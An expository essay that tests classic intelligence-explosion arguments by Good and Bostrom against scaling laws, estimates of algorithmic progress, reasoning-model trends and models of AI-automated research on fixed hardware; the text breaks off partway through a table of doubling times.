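# Where rapid AI self-improvement could come from: better software, human knowledge and more hardware

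## What rapid self-improvement means and its three proposed sources

An intelligence explosion is progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that speeds up because AI systems do the work of improving AI. People had the idea long before any machine could do such work. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and in 1959 the statistician I. J. Good described using a good enough machine to design a better one. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes both passages in a timeline of early arguments on the subject.

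In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the question in its usual modern form by asking how quickly a machine of roughly human ability could become far more able than any human. Bostrom suggested three possible sources of a fast gain: better algorithms, the knowledge that humans have already written down, and more hardware. These were guesses about machines of an unknown kind, because nobody had yet built a large language model, the type of program that learns by predicting text and underlies most current AI systems. The guesses can now be checked against machines that exist.

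### Good's argument

The classic statement is from 1965. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that can far surpass the cleverest human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
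4. Those machines design better ones still, and human intelligence is soon far behind.

Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Step 3 follows from the definition, so the argument depends on steps 1 and 4. Step 1 is a forecast that Good thought would more likely than not come true within the twentieth century, but it did not. He was more accurate about the design, expecting a very large artificial neural network that people would teach partly by reward and punishment. Step 4 has a gap because the definition doesn't specify how much better each new machine is than the last, or how long it takes to design. If each generation brought half the improvement of the one before, the gains would continue forever but never total more than twice the first one.

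The scientist B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that one costing twice as much could be ultraintelligent. This was his one guess about how much intelligence extra resources would add, and he gave no evidence for it.

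### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom tried to fill the gap with a simple model of speed:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

In the critique *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) defines optimization power as the amount of quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one more unit. At first the effort comes from human engineers. Bostrom used "crossover" for the point after which most of it comes from the system itself.

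Suppose that the system supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence *I*, so that optimization power is *cI* for some constant *c*. Suppose also that recalcitrance stays at a constant value *k*. Then:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{cI}{k}$$

$$I(t) = I_0\, e^{(c/k)t}$$

The first equation describes something that grows in proportion to its own size, like money at compound interest. The second is its solution, where *I*₀ is the starting level. Growth is exponential, so intelligence doubles at regular intervals. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* starts from the same two equations, with an animal population as the example.

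Exponential growth can be slow. Thorstad points out that a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 percent a year, and twenty years even with a doubling every two years. Bostrom called a rise from human level to superintelligence slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. He thought a slow rise was the least likely of the three.

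Which of these cases occurs depends on how recalcitrance changes as the system improves. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) considers what happens if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, for instance because the system makes the easy discoveries first. The extra effort and the extra difficulty then cancel, so the rate of improvement becomes constant and there is no explosion. Bostrom considered the opposite case, in which recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. The rate of improvement is then proportional to *I*², and intelligence would become infinite within a finite time, 18 months in Bostrom's worked example.

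Bostrom based that assumption on the history of computing systems, which had doubled in capacity about every 18 months while, he supposed, the effort behind them stayed roughly constant. Thorstad replies that the effort grew, since keeping the trend in computer chips going took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. This seems a fair objection to Bostrom's evidence, but it concerns chips, and the recalcitrance of software could change differently.

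Bostrom also gave no units for intelligence, effort or recalcitrance, as Benthall observes, so nobody can fit the equation to data as it stands. Testing it requires replacing *I* with something measurable.

### Algorithms, content and hardware

Bostrom's case for low recalcitrance in machines names three things that one could improve.

Algorithms are the methods a system uses to learn and reason. Bostrom imagined a project that lacks only one key insight, so that when a single programmer discovers it, the system passes human level in one leap.

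Content is what a system knows, as distinct from how it learns. Thorstad repeats Bostrom's example of a system that has trained only on a small database and then takes in the whole Library of Congress.

Hardware is the computers on which a system trains and runs. A project with a working system and enough money could scale up by a factor of ten or a hundred by buying more machines, without any new ideas.

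Each of these sources could give a large gain. Whether it could give an explosion depends on whether it is an overhang or a feedback loop. An overhang is a stock of unused hardware, knowledge or ideas that a system could exploit at once. Suppose a system's ability doubles every year, and its owners then find enough idle computers to make it ten times as able overnight. The system jumps ahead by a little more than three years, but once all the computers are in use, its ability goes back to doubling every year.

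A feedback loop is a process in which each gain in ability raises the rate of further gains. Bostrom's equation describes one whenever the system contributes to its own optimization power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written at length on the intelligence explosion, calls this "cognitive reinvestment". In the same financial terms, a feedback loop is like a rate of return, while an overhang is like an inheritance.

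If the system in the example is already working on its own improvement, a tenfold jump in ability also means ten times as much effort goes into the next improvement. With constant recalcitrance, the doubling time stays the same because the next doubling is also ten times as large. The jump shortens later doublings only if recalcitrance falls as ability rises. It could also carry a system past the crossover point earlier than its developers expected.

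Algorithms, content and hardware can each involve both a stock that gets used up and a loop that continues. Buying existing chips uses up a stock, while AI systems that help to design and manufacture better chips could be part of a loop. The text that humans have written is also a stock, but a system might go on learning from material it generates. Researchers can find a missing insight only once, but research continues. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, includes a comment that the hardware and content overhangs are "one-off events" that developers will probably have used up by the time a machine reaches human level.

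### How developers make and run a model

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and have the network predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the correct tokens more probable.

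In a later stage, called reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing code that has to pass a set of tests. The training program scores the attempts and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In pretraining the model learns only from text it is given, whereas in RL it learns from its own attempts.

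Inference is running the finished model, whose parameters no longer change. The model produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and predicts the next. Each token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Developers can use more inference compute by running many copies at once or having each copy write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers.

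Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token coming next, and the overall loss is the average over all tokens. Lower is better. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. A loss of 2 is equivalent to an even choice among about seven tokens. Two losses can be compared only if they were measured on the same text, split into tokens in the same way, because some text is harder to predict.

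### What more compute buys

Training compute, written *C*, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. For a model with *N* parameters that trains on *D* tokens, a good approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Two of the six operations are used to make the prediction, and about four to calculate how to adjust the parameter. DeepMind's language model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

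Chinchilla was the product of a study of how best to spend such a budget. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula for the loss:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

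*E* is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since nobody can foresee every next word. The second term is the penalty for the network's limited size, and the third is the penalty for the limited amount of text it has seen. Together these two terms make up the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *α* at 0.34 and *β* at 0.28.

For a fixed budget, a bigger model means fewer tokens. The best split is the one at which a little more of either would no longer help. It makes *N* grow as *C* to the power *β*/(*α* + *β*), and *D* as *C* to the power *α*/(*α* + *β*). With those values in the formula, both penalties shrink at the same rate:

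$$L - E \;\propto\; C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)} = C^{-0.154}$$

Ten times the compute therefore leaves 10^−0.154, or about 70 percent, of the reducible loss. Another tenfold increase leaves about 70 percent of that, so a hundredfold increase cuts the reducible loss roughly in half.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points behind the 2022 fit from a published chart and found that the formula matched them poorly. The fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the original study's lead authors later confirmed, and rounding in the published numbers added to the mismatch. With the corrected exponents, 0.35 and 0.37, ten times as much compute removes about 34 percent of the reducible loss instead of 30. The correction matters more for the best split between parameters and training tokens. The old exponents implied about 70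 tokens per parameter, while the new ones imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used for Chinchilla, based on their other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio hardly changes with *C* when the two exponents are nearly equal, so one ratio can serve for both small and large budgets.

If reducible loss is substituted for intelligence in Bostrom's equation, recalcitrance looks high and rising, because each further 30 percent cut in the loss takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Good's guess that double the cost would buy ultraintelligence also looks doubtful, since doubling the compute removes only about 10 percent of the reducible loss. Thorstad counts scaling laws of this kind among the reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion.

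But small differences in loss can go with large differences in what a model can do. Chinchilla and an older DeepMind model, Gopher, used the same amount of training compute, but Gopher had four times as many parameters and was trained on about a fifth as much text. The 2022 formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, a difference of about 3 percent. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent, more than seven points above Gopher. The scaling law also covers only pretraining, not what a model gains from RL or from more compute at inference.

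Developers also don't always want the lowest loss for a given training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes how they deliberately train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model costs less to run every time somebody uses it.

Of Bostrom's three sources, more hardware raises *C*, the supply of human writing limits *D*, and better algorithms lower the loss that a given amount of compute can reach. To put the gain from algorithms on the same scale as hardware, researchers use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same loss as an old one with a quarter of the operations, a training run of 10²⁴ operations with the new method counts as 4 × 10²⁴ of effective compute.

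Chinchilla's recipe is itself an example. Before 2022 developers followed an earlier scaling law, under which ten times the compute should go into a model 5.5 times as large with only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the old rule needed 1.75 times as much compute as the new one to reach the same loss for models the size of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and four times as much for models the size of PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters. This gain required no extra chips, but developers can get it only once, because they can't improve the ratio further after correcting it. Since the gain was more than twice as large for big models as for small ones, a figure for effective compute holds only near the scale at which it was measured.

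## One large insight or many small ones: how AI software improves

Bostrom's argument that one missing insight could carry a system past human level in a single leap depends on four premises:

1. Only one idea is missing.
2. Everything else the system needs, such as hardware, data and other software, is ready.
3. The idea works as soon as someone has it, without years of refinement.
4. With the idea in place, the rest of the system is good enough to carry it far beyond human level, and not just up to it.

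If programmers take a long time to find the insight, we would expect the system to go far beyond human level once they do, because everything else will have improved in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, an idea that arrives three years late can be used with about 125 times as much compute as if it had arrived on time. Part of the leap would therefore come from a hardware overhang, meaning compute that was already available but couldn't be used as effectively without the insight.

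The 2018 essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls it "grossly implausible" that one insight could be all that is missing. It argues that human intelligence is too complex for that, and that AI research had advanced slowly but steadily for sixty years. A reader replied that progress had sometimes been quite jumpy.

The replies also quote Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who doubts that important ideas work right away. He knew of no really good historical example of this. People had almost always found the key insight long before they needed it, or had found a weak version and then improved it over many years. The best exception was nuclear weapons, where physics explains the jump. Nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, and a chain reaction needs a large minimum scale.

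In 2020 the research group AI Impacts reported on a more systematic search for exceptions. Across several dozen technological trends, it found ten events that produced a jump worth more than a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate. They include nuclear weapons and a superconductor from the 1980s that works at unusually high temperatures. But some of the others, such as the George Washington Bridge, are just very big, and owe more to a decision to build on that scale than to a new idea. Large jumps are therefore rare, and insight is only one of their causes.

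### The 2008 debate

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in 2008. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool whose tools improve one another so quickly that it expects to enter and dominate most industries. Yudkowsky replied that to convince an investor it had even a tiny chance, the company would need something of the "same order of Cool" as the invention of animal brains or human brains.

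Yudkowsky thought an AI project could have an insight that large. Human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, and evolution made the change in a few million years, yet only humans have built rockets. This suggested to him that intelligence rests on a few deep principles, and that finding one of them makes many kinds of problems easier to solve at once.

Hanson argued from economic history that famous inventions account for only a small part of growth, and that most of it comes from a huge number of small improvements that people make in different places and copy from each other. He thought an AI system would also need a great many separate pieces of knowledge, so a single project would be unlikely to get far ahead of everyone else.

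One can state the dispute as a question about how much of the total gain in algorithms' efficiency came from the biggest idea. Yudkowsky's view implies a large share, and Hanson's implies a small one. Gains in efficiency multiply, so the fair way to divide the total is by logarithms. If algorithms have become 1,000 times as efficient, and one idea gave a factor of 100 while all the others together gave a factor of 10, the big idea accounts for two-thirds of the progress.

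The transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, is the obvious candidate for the biggest idea in language models. The usual design before it was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. A transformer computes each prediction directly from all the earlier tokens, and during training it can process a whole passage in parallel.

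### Algorithmic progress as a steady trend

Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the total in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from the Chinchilla scaling law and assumed that better methods have the same effect as a larger model and more text. For a model published in year *Y*, with *Y*₀ as a reference year, they defined an effective size and an effective amount of data:

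$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,e^{g_N (Y-Y_0)} \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D\,e^{g_D (Y-Y_0)}$$

These replace *N* and *D* in the scaling law. The constants *g*_N and *g*_D are the yearly rates of algorithmic progress. Training compute is proportional to *N* times *D*, so the two rates add up, and effective compute doubles every

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{g_N + g_D}$$

years. If better methods doubled the effective size every two years and the effective data every year, for example, effective compute would double every eight months.

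To estimate the rates, Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models on three standard test texts, two from Wikipedia and one mostly from newspapers. For 231 of the models they knew the size, the amount of training data, the date and the loss. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted the results of models left out of the fit.

Their preferred version gives a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. So the compute needed to reach a given loss fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives nearly the same range, 2 to 6 times a year.

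The trend comes to a gain of about 22,000 times when extended from 2014 to 2023. The compute that developers actually used grew about a millionfold over the same years, so hardware and spending contributed more than algorithms did. Ho and colleagues warned that they had not observed a gain of even 10,000 times between any two models in their data.

They also estimated the transformer's contribution by adding a term for it to the formula. Switching to a transformer was worth as much as multiplying compute by 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of the total, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. They found no clear slowdown after the transformer arrived. On these numbers Hanson looks right, because even the most important idea of the period was a modest part of a steady advance.

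But the formula assumes this steadiness. It attributes anything that makes later models better to the passage of time, so it can't be used to distinguish many small inventions from a few large ones, or better algorithms from better text. Ho later wrote in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, that the formula also treats all laboratories as equally skilled at any given date. If the laboratories with the most computers also have the best methods, the fit can't separate the two advantages. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate of improvement could be as much as nine times slower for this reason, which Ho calls "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

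### Taking a transformer apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of individual innovations in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. In experiments called ablations, they replaced one component of a small modern transformer with an older version, retrained the model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimizer, which is the rule for adjusting the parameters, and the method for tracking word order.

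Most of the changes were worth less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the transformer design itself, made the small model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Multiplying the separate effects would have given 21.7, so their benefits partly overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues then multiplied the 7.9 by published estimates for changes they hadn't tested: 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The result was about 76, which left a factor of 290 of the 22,000 unaccounted for.

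Their explanation is that some innovations are worth more at larger scale. Suppose that the reducible loss of an LSTM falls as *C*^−*p* and that of a transformer falls faster, as *C*^−*q*. Let *f*(*C*) be the gain from switching, meaning that a transformer with compute *C*/*f* does as well as an LSTM with compute *C*. Setting the two losses equal gives

$$f(C) \;\propto\; C^{\,1-p/q}$$

If *p* were 0.08 and *q* were 0.10, the gain would grow as *C* to the power 0.2. A thousandfold increase in compute would then make the transformer's advantage four times as large, without any change to the transformer itself.

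Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training both designs at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters for the transformers and 20 million for the LSTMs. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. By contrast, transformers with and without the post-2017 refinements improved with scale at almost the same rate, so those refinements give about the same gain at any size.

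They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from the LSTM to an early transformer contributes a factor of 352. Chinchilla's correction to the balance between model size and data contributes another factor of 3.7, and all the innovations that don't depend on scale together contribute 2.6. The product is about 3,360, which is within a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues estimated.

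In this accounting, the transformer makes up 72 percent of the progress rather than 20 percent, and most of the progress that seemed to come from many inventions came from one invention run on growing hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) explains the difference with an imaginary history in which developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then only buy more computers until 2025. If the advantage over LSTMs grows tenfold in that time, measuring progress by date will show a tenfold algorithmic gain in years when no algorithm improved. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point about mixture-of-experts transformers trained with ever more compute. These models become about 63 percent more efficient every year when measured against LSTMs, but show no progress when measured against ordinary transformers, because their advantage stays fixed at two times.

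The figure of 352 is uncertain. Ho points out that the LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations. The extrapolation therefore covers about five orders of magnitude. Few people have tried to tune LSTMs for large scale, and better tuning might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in each direction, and the transformer and the Chinchilla correction still made up most of the gain they had accounted for. The growth of the advantage from 7.9 to 29 is firmer evidence because it comes from models of the kind they trained.

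If these results are roughly right, Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about how progress is distributed. But they count against Bostrom's leap, because the big idea, the transformer, did not deliver its full value at once. In a small test it would have looked like only a useful improvement. The rest of its value came over the following years, and only to developers who kept buying hardware.

The order of events could be different next time, however. In 2017 nobody was training language models with 10²² operations. If someone now found a design that improved on the transformer's scaling as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM's, the large computers would already exist, and a developer could collect most of the gain in a single training run. This is probably the most realistic version of the missing-insight argument, but somebody would have to recognize the design first. Gundlach and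 colleagues note that such an idea may look unimpressive in small experiments, or even worse than existing methods, so finding it could take a lot of compute as well as a clever researcher.

### What the experiments left out

Critics of these experiments object that they covered only a handful of innovations, while the best open models use dozens. One of these, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 from December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model. Such models contain many small networks called experts, and a routing step chooses a few of them for each token, so the model can have many parameters without using them all for each token. In most of its layers, DeepSeek-V3 has 256 of these experts and uses eight per token, along with one that is always active. Gundlach and colleagues did not test this kind of model and took a factor of 2 for the whole family from earlier literature. They also left out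 Muon, a newer optimizer that its supporters credit with a factor of about 2 by itself.

The reply is that they set out to explain an estimate that ends in 2023, and that most of these techniques came later. That is a good answer for the period they studied, but progress may have changed since. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, sees some signs that it has. Large laboratories have adopted bigger design changes than between 2022 and 2024, when they mostly scaled up models and data, and the Muon optimizer has begun to replace the older one.

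After readers objected to an earlier draft, Byrnes raised the factor for mixture-of-experts models to 3 and added another factor of 2 to allow for everything else that nobody had measured. His revised guess is that changes to the core learning algorithm have given at most about a factor of 10 since 2018, not counting the transformer itself. That is about 30 percent a year, much slower than a doubling every eight months.

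Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given a far higher figure. In a 2025 essay that Byrnes quotes, he wrote that every leading company regularly finds "compute multipliers", often small ones of about 1.2, sometimes medium ones of about 2 and occasionally very large ones of about 10. He guessed that the combined gain was about 4 times a year. If their effects multiplied in full, two medium discoveries or about eight small ones would be enough to produce that gain in a year.

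Byrnes suspects that some of this is double counting. Suppose a company's chips do useful work 60 percent of the time. It buys more chips, communication between them becomes harder, and the figure drops to 40 percent. Its engineers then find a way to bring it back to 60. They might record an improvement of 1.5 times, but overall the company has only added hardware and kept its efficiency constant. Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, and Amodei has seen results that no outsider has. Still, gains of this kind have a ceiling, because chips can't be busy more than 100 percent of the time.

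An efficiency figure can also miss the main benefit of a small improvement. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, argue that better model designs helped mainly by making large amounts of compute usable. As models grow, training can become unstable, memory can run out and communication can slow training down. A fix for one of these problems may save no compute in a small experiment but make a large run possible. This supports Hanson's view more than the ablations do, because although the transformer's advantage grows with scale, developers needed many small inventions to train at large scale.

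### How much of the gain is better data

Patel and Han's own experiment addressed a different omission. They took one published model recipe and one public collection of training text from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, then trained new models with different combinations of recipe and text. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the oldest text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest text came from scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a program that predicts which pages will improve a model.

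With 10¹⁹ operations of training, newer text improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold, as measured by scores on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Changing both together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, well below the 44-fold gain found by multiplying the two separate results. As in the work of Gundlach and colleagues, combining separately measured improvements overstates their joint effect.

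These models were tiny by current standards, and Patel and Han think careful filtering may matter less for large ones, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Most of the improvement came from choosing better parts of the same web pages. Patel and Han describe this as using up a finite stock, so it is closer to an overhang than to a feedback loop.

A more practical comparison supports the same conclusion. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, published a small model called nanochat that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, so the cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years. Byrnes suggests this could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from better use of the chips and 8 from better data, but he did not measure any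 of these separately. If the split is about right, software of all kinds improved by a factor of 100, or slightly less than doubling each year, and no single part dominates.

### Estimates from 2026

Several newer studies use benchmark scores instead of loss, which lets them include more recent models. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) collected training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult set of exam questions, for 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. They then separated the effect of compute from the effects of release date and company.

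Methods that spread across the whole field made models 7.5 times as efficient between the first year of the data and the last nine months, or about 3.4 times a year measured between the midpoints of the two periods. At the frontier, however, compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance, and better methods improved small models more than they improved the best ones.

The same data bear on Hanson's claim that one project is unlikely to get far ahead by itself. Mertens and colleagues found lasting differences in efficiency between companies, so some firms have methods that others lack. But within a single company, a model near the top of the range used its compute about 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom. A firm that had such a powerful secret and could apply it at will would presumably not release so many inefficient models. Part of the spread may come from specialization,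 since a model tuned for exam questions will look efficient on an exam.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined how high a model can score with a given amount of pretraining compute, and whether that limit has changed. Using about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026, they estimated the limit from earlier generations and checked it against later ones. The limit stayed about the same on four of six benchmarks but kept rising in mathematical reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with a general severalfold gain each year, and suggests that recent improvements at a fixed amount of pretraining compute have been uneven.

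Other estimates are higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about 6 times a year from a 2025 study by Ho and colleagues. Ho's best guess in the later review is about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. That guess covers RL as well as pretraining, and he says it might change from one day to the next.

The range is wide partly because comparing models with similar scores can give absurd results when the models were released close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month, it would compound to a 244-million-fold gain in a year.

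Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined four estimates of how fast AI software improves and arrived at about 2.5 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. He prioritizes the inference compute needed for a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions, because that determines how many AI researchers a given number of chips could run. This compute has fallen by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

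| Source | What the estimate covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a given loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7× (1.8–6.3×) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same period, rebuilt from experiments and extrapolated | 2.1× |
| Byrnes | Core learning algorithm since 2018, without the transformer | about 1.3× |
| Patel and Han | Small models on easy questions, 2019–2025, including data | 1.6× |
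| Mertens and colleagues | Methods shared across the field, exam scores, 2022–2025 | about 3.4× |
| Tadepalli | Four estimates combined, mainly inference | 2.5× (1.5–7.5×) |
| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess for all training, including RL | 10× (2–50×) |

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The low figures are for small models or for the learning algorithm alone. The high ones include gains from better data, growing scale and RL, and are based on benchmarks that developers try to do well on.

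### Reasoning models as a breakthrough

The most recent candidate for a large insight is the reasoning model. Developers use RL to train these models to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Ho and a colleague estimated that early reasoning models did as well on science and mathematics benchmarks as ordinary models trained with about ten times the compute. That would put the idea in the top class of Amodei's multipliers.

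The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score, indicates the size of the jump. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and GPT-4.5, one of the last major models without this kind of reasoning, scored about 137 in February 2025. The full version of o1 had already scored 142 two months earlier. At the pace of improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the gap between GPT-4.5 and o1 equals about ten months of progress. This estimate is rough because the scores have margins of error of several points.

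Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines whether the trend itself changed. It uses four measures:

- the ECI;
- the time horizon published by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time;
- an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that a model solves by writing code.

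For each measure, the analysts fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. They fitted each curve to the early data only, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the test. This procedure penalizes curves that fit past data closely but predict badly.

On the first three measures, the best predictor overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models starts higher, which is the one-off jump, and rises two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so these data don't determine the exact growth rate.

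WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, and developers have not aimed their RL at this kind of test. Only about a year of the data came from before reasoning models, which makes a change of trend harder to detect. Epoch AI adds that the three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers automatically. This pattern fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that models kept advancing in mathematics but not on most other benchmarks.

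The timing is less clear than the two lines suggest. In another analysis by Epoch AI, growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, five months before o1-preview came out, while growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent in October. Developers also began using more inference compute and RL at around the same time, so the idea of reasoning models can't explain all of the speedup.

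Reasoning models meet only some of Bostrom's conditions. The jump came quickly once the method worked, but it was worth about a year of progress, and a series of better versions followed the first, much as Christiano would have predicted.

RL also needed more than a new idea. It is much older than language models, but it can only reward success if the model sometimes succeeds. Millidge argues that RL began to work because ordinary language models had become good enough to solve some of the problems by themselves. Ho thinks the same training would probably have been a waste of time with a model as weak as GPT-2. This is the reverse of Bostrom's story, because the insight came before the rest of the system was good enough to use it.

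The faster trend after the jump is harder to explain with one insight. An idea that gives a one-time gain should raise the line without making it steeper. A steeper line could mean that the new method made many further improvements possible, or that developers were quickly increasing the compute they used for RL from a low starting point. In the second case, the faster growth would last only until RL took up a large share of the available hardware.

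Byrnes still expects something like Bostrom's leap, but not from language models. He thinks a different kind of AI will replace them, one that needs little compute and does not depend on human text. In his view, once researchers start on the right approach, they quickly get close to the best that the available hardware and data allow. He takes the modest gains since the transformer as weak evidence for this, because they suggest its designers left little to improve. Even if he is right about language models, we can't tell from their history whether such an alternative exists or how far above human level it could get.

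## Can AI research keep speeding itself up?

Human researchers produced most of the software gains measured so far, and the work took more researchers every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. If AI systems did the research, better software would increase the number of researchers without new hardware, creating a feedback loop. A method that halves the computation needed to run a model lets the same computers run twice as many copies of it, and the extra copies can look for the next method.

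### The loop on fixed hardware

Suppose AI systems can do every part of AI research and the stock of computers stays fixed. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a toy example of this in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough to run two researchers on the same computers.

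Ideas then get harder to find. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes eighteen, two researchers need three months for the second and four need four and a half months for the third, so progress slows down. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the second takes a month and a half, the third takes just over a month, and progress speeds up. The number of researchers doubles each time, so progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

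One number captures this. The returns to research, written *r*, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Let *A* be the efficiency of the software and *E* the total research effort so far, in units that make the constant equal to 1:

$$A = E^{\,r} \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = cA$$

The second equation describes full automation on fixed hardware, where research effort per month is proportional to *A*. Turning the first equation around gives *E* = *A*^(1/*r*), so each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the last. Twice as many researchers share that work, which means that the time *T* for each doubling changes by the factor

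$$\frac{T_{\text{next}}}{T} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r-1}$$

If *r* is exactly 1, the factor is 1 and growth is exponential. Above 1, each doubling is faster than the last, and below 1 each is slower. Here are two cases that both start with a doubling time of three months:

| Doubling | Months if *r* = 0.7 | Months if *r* = 1.5 |
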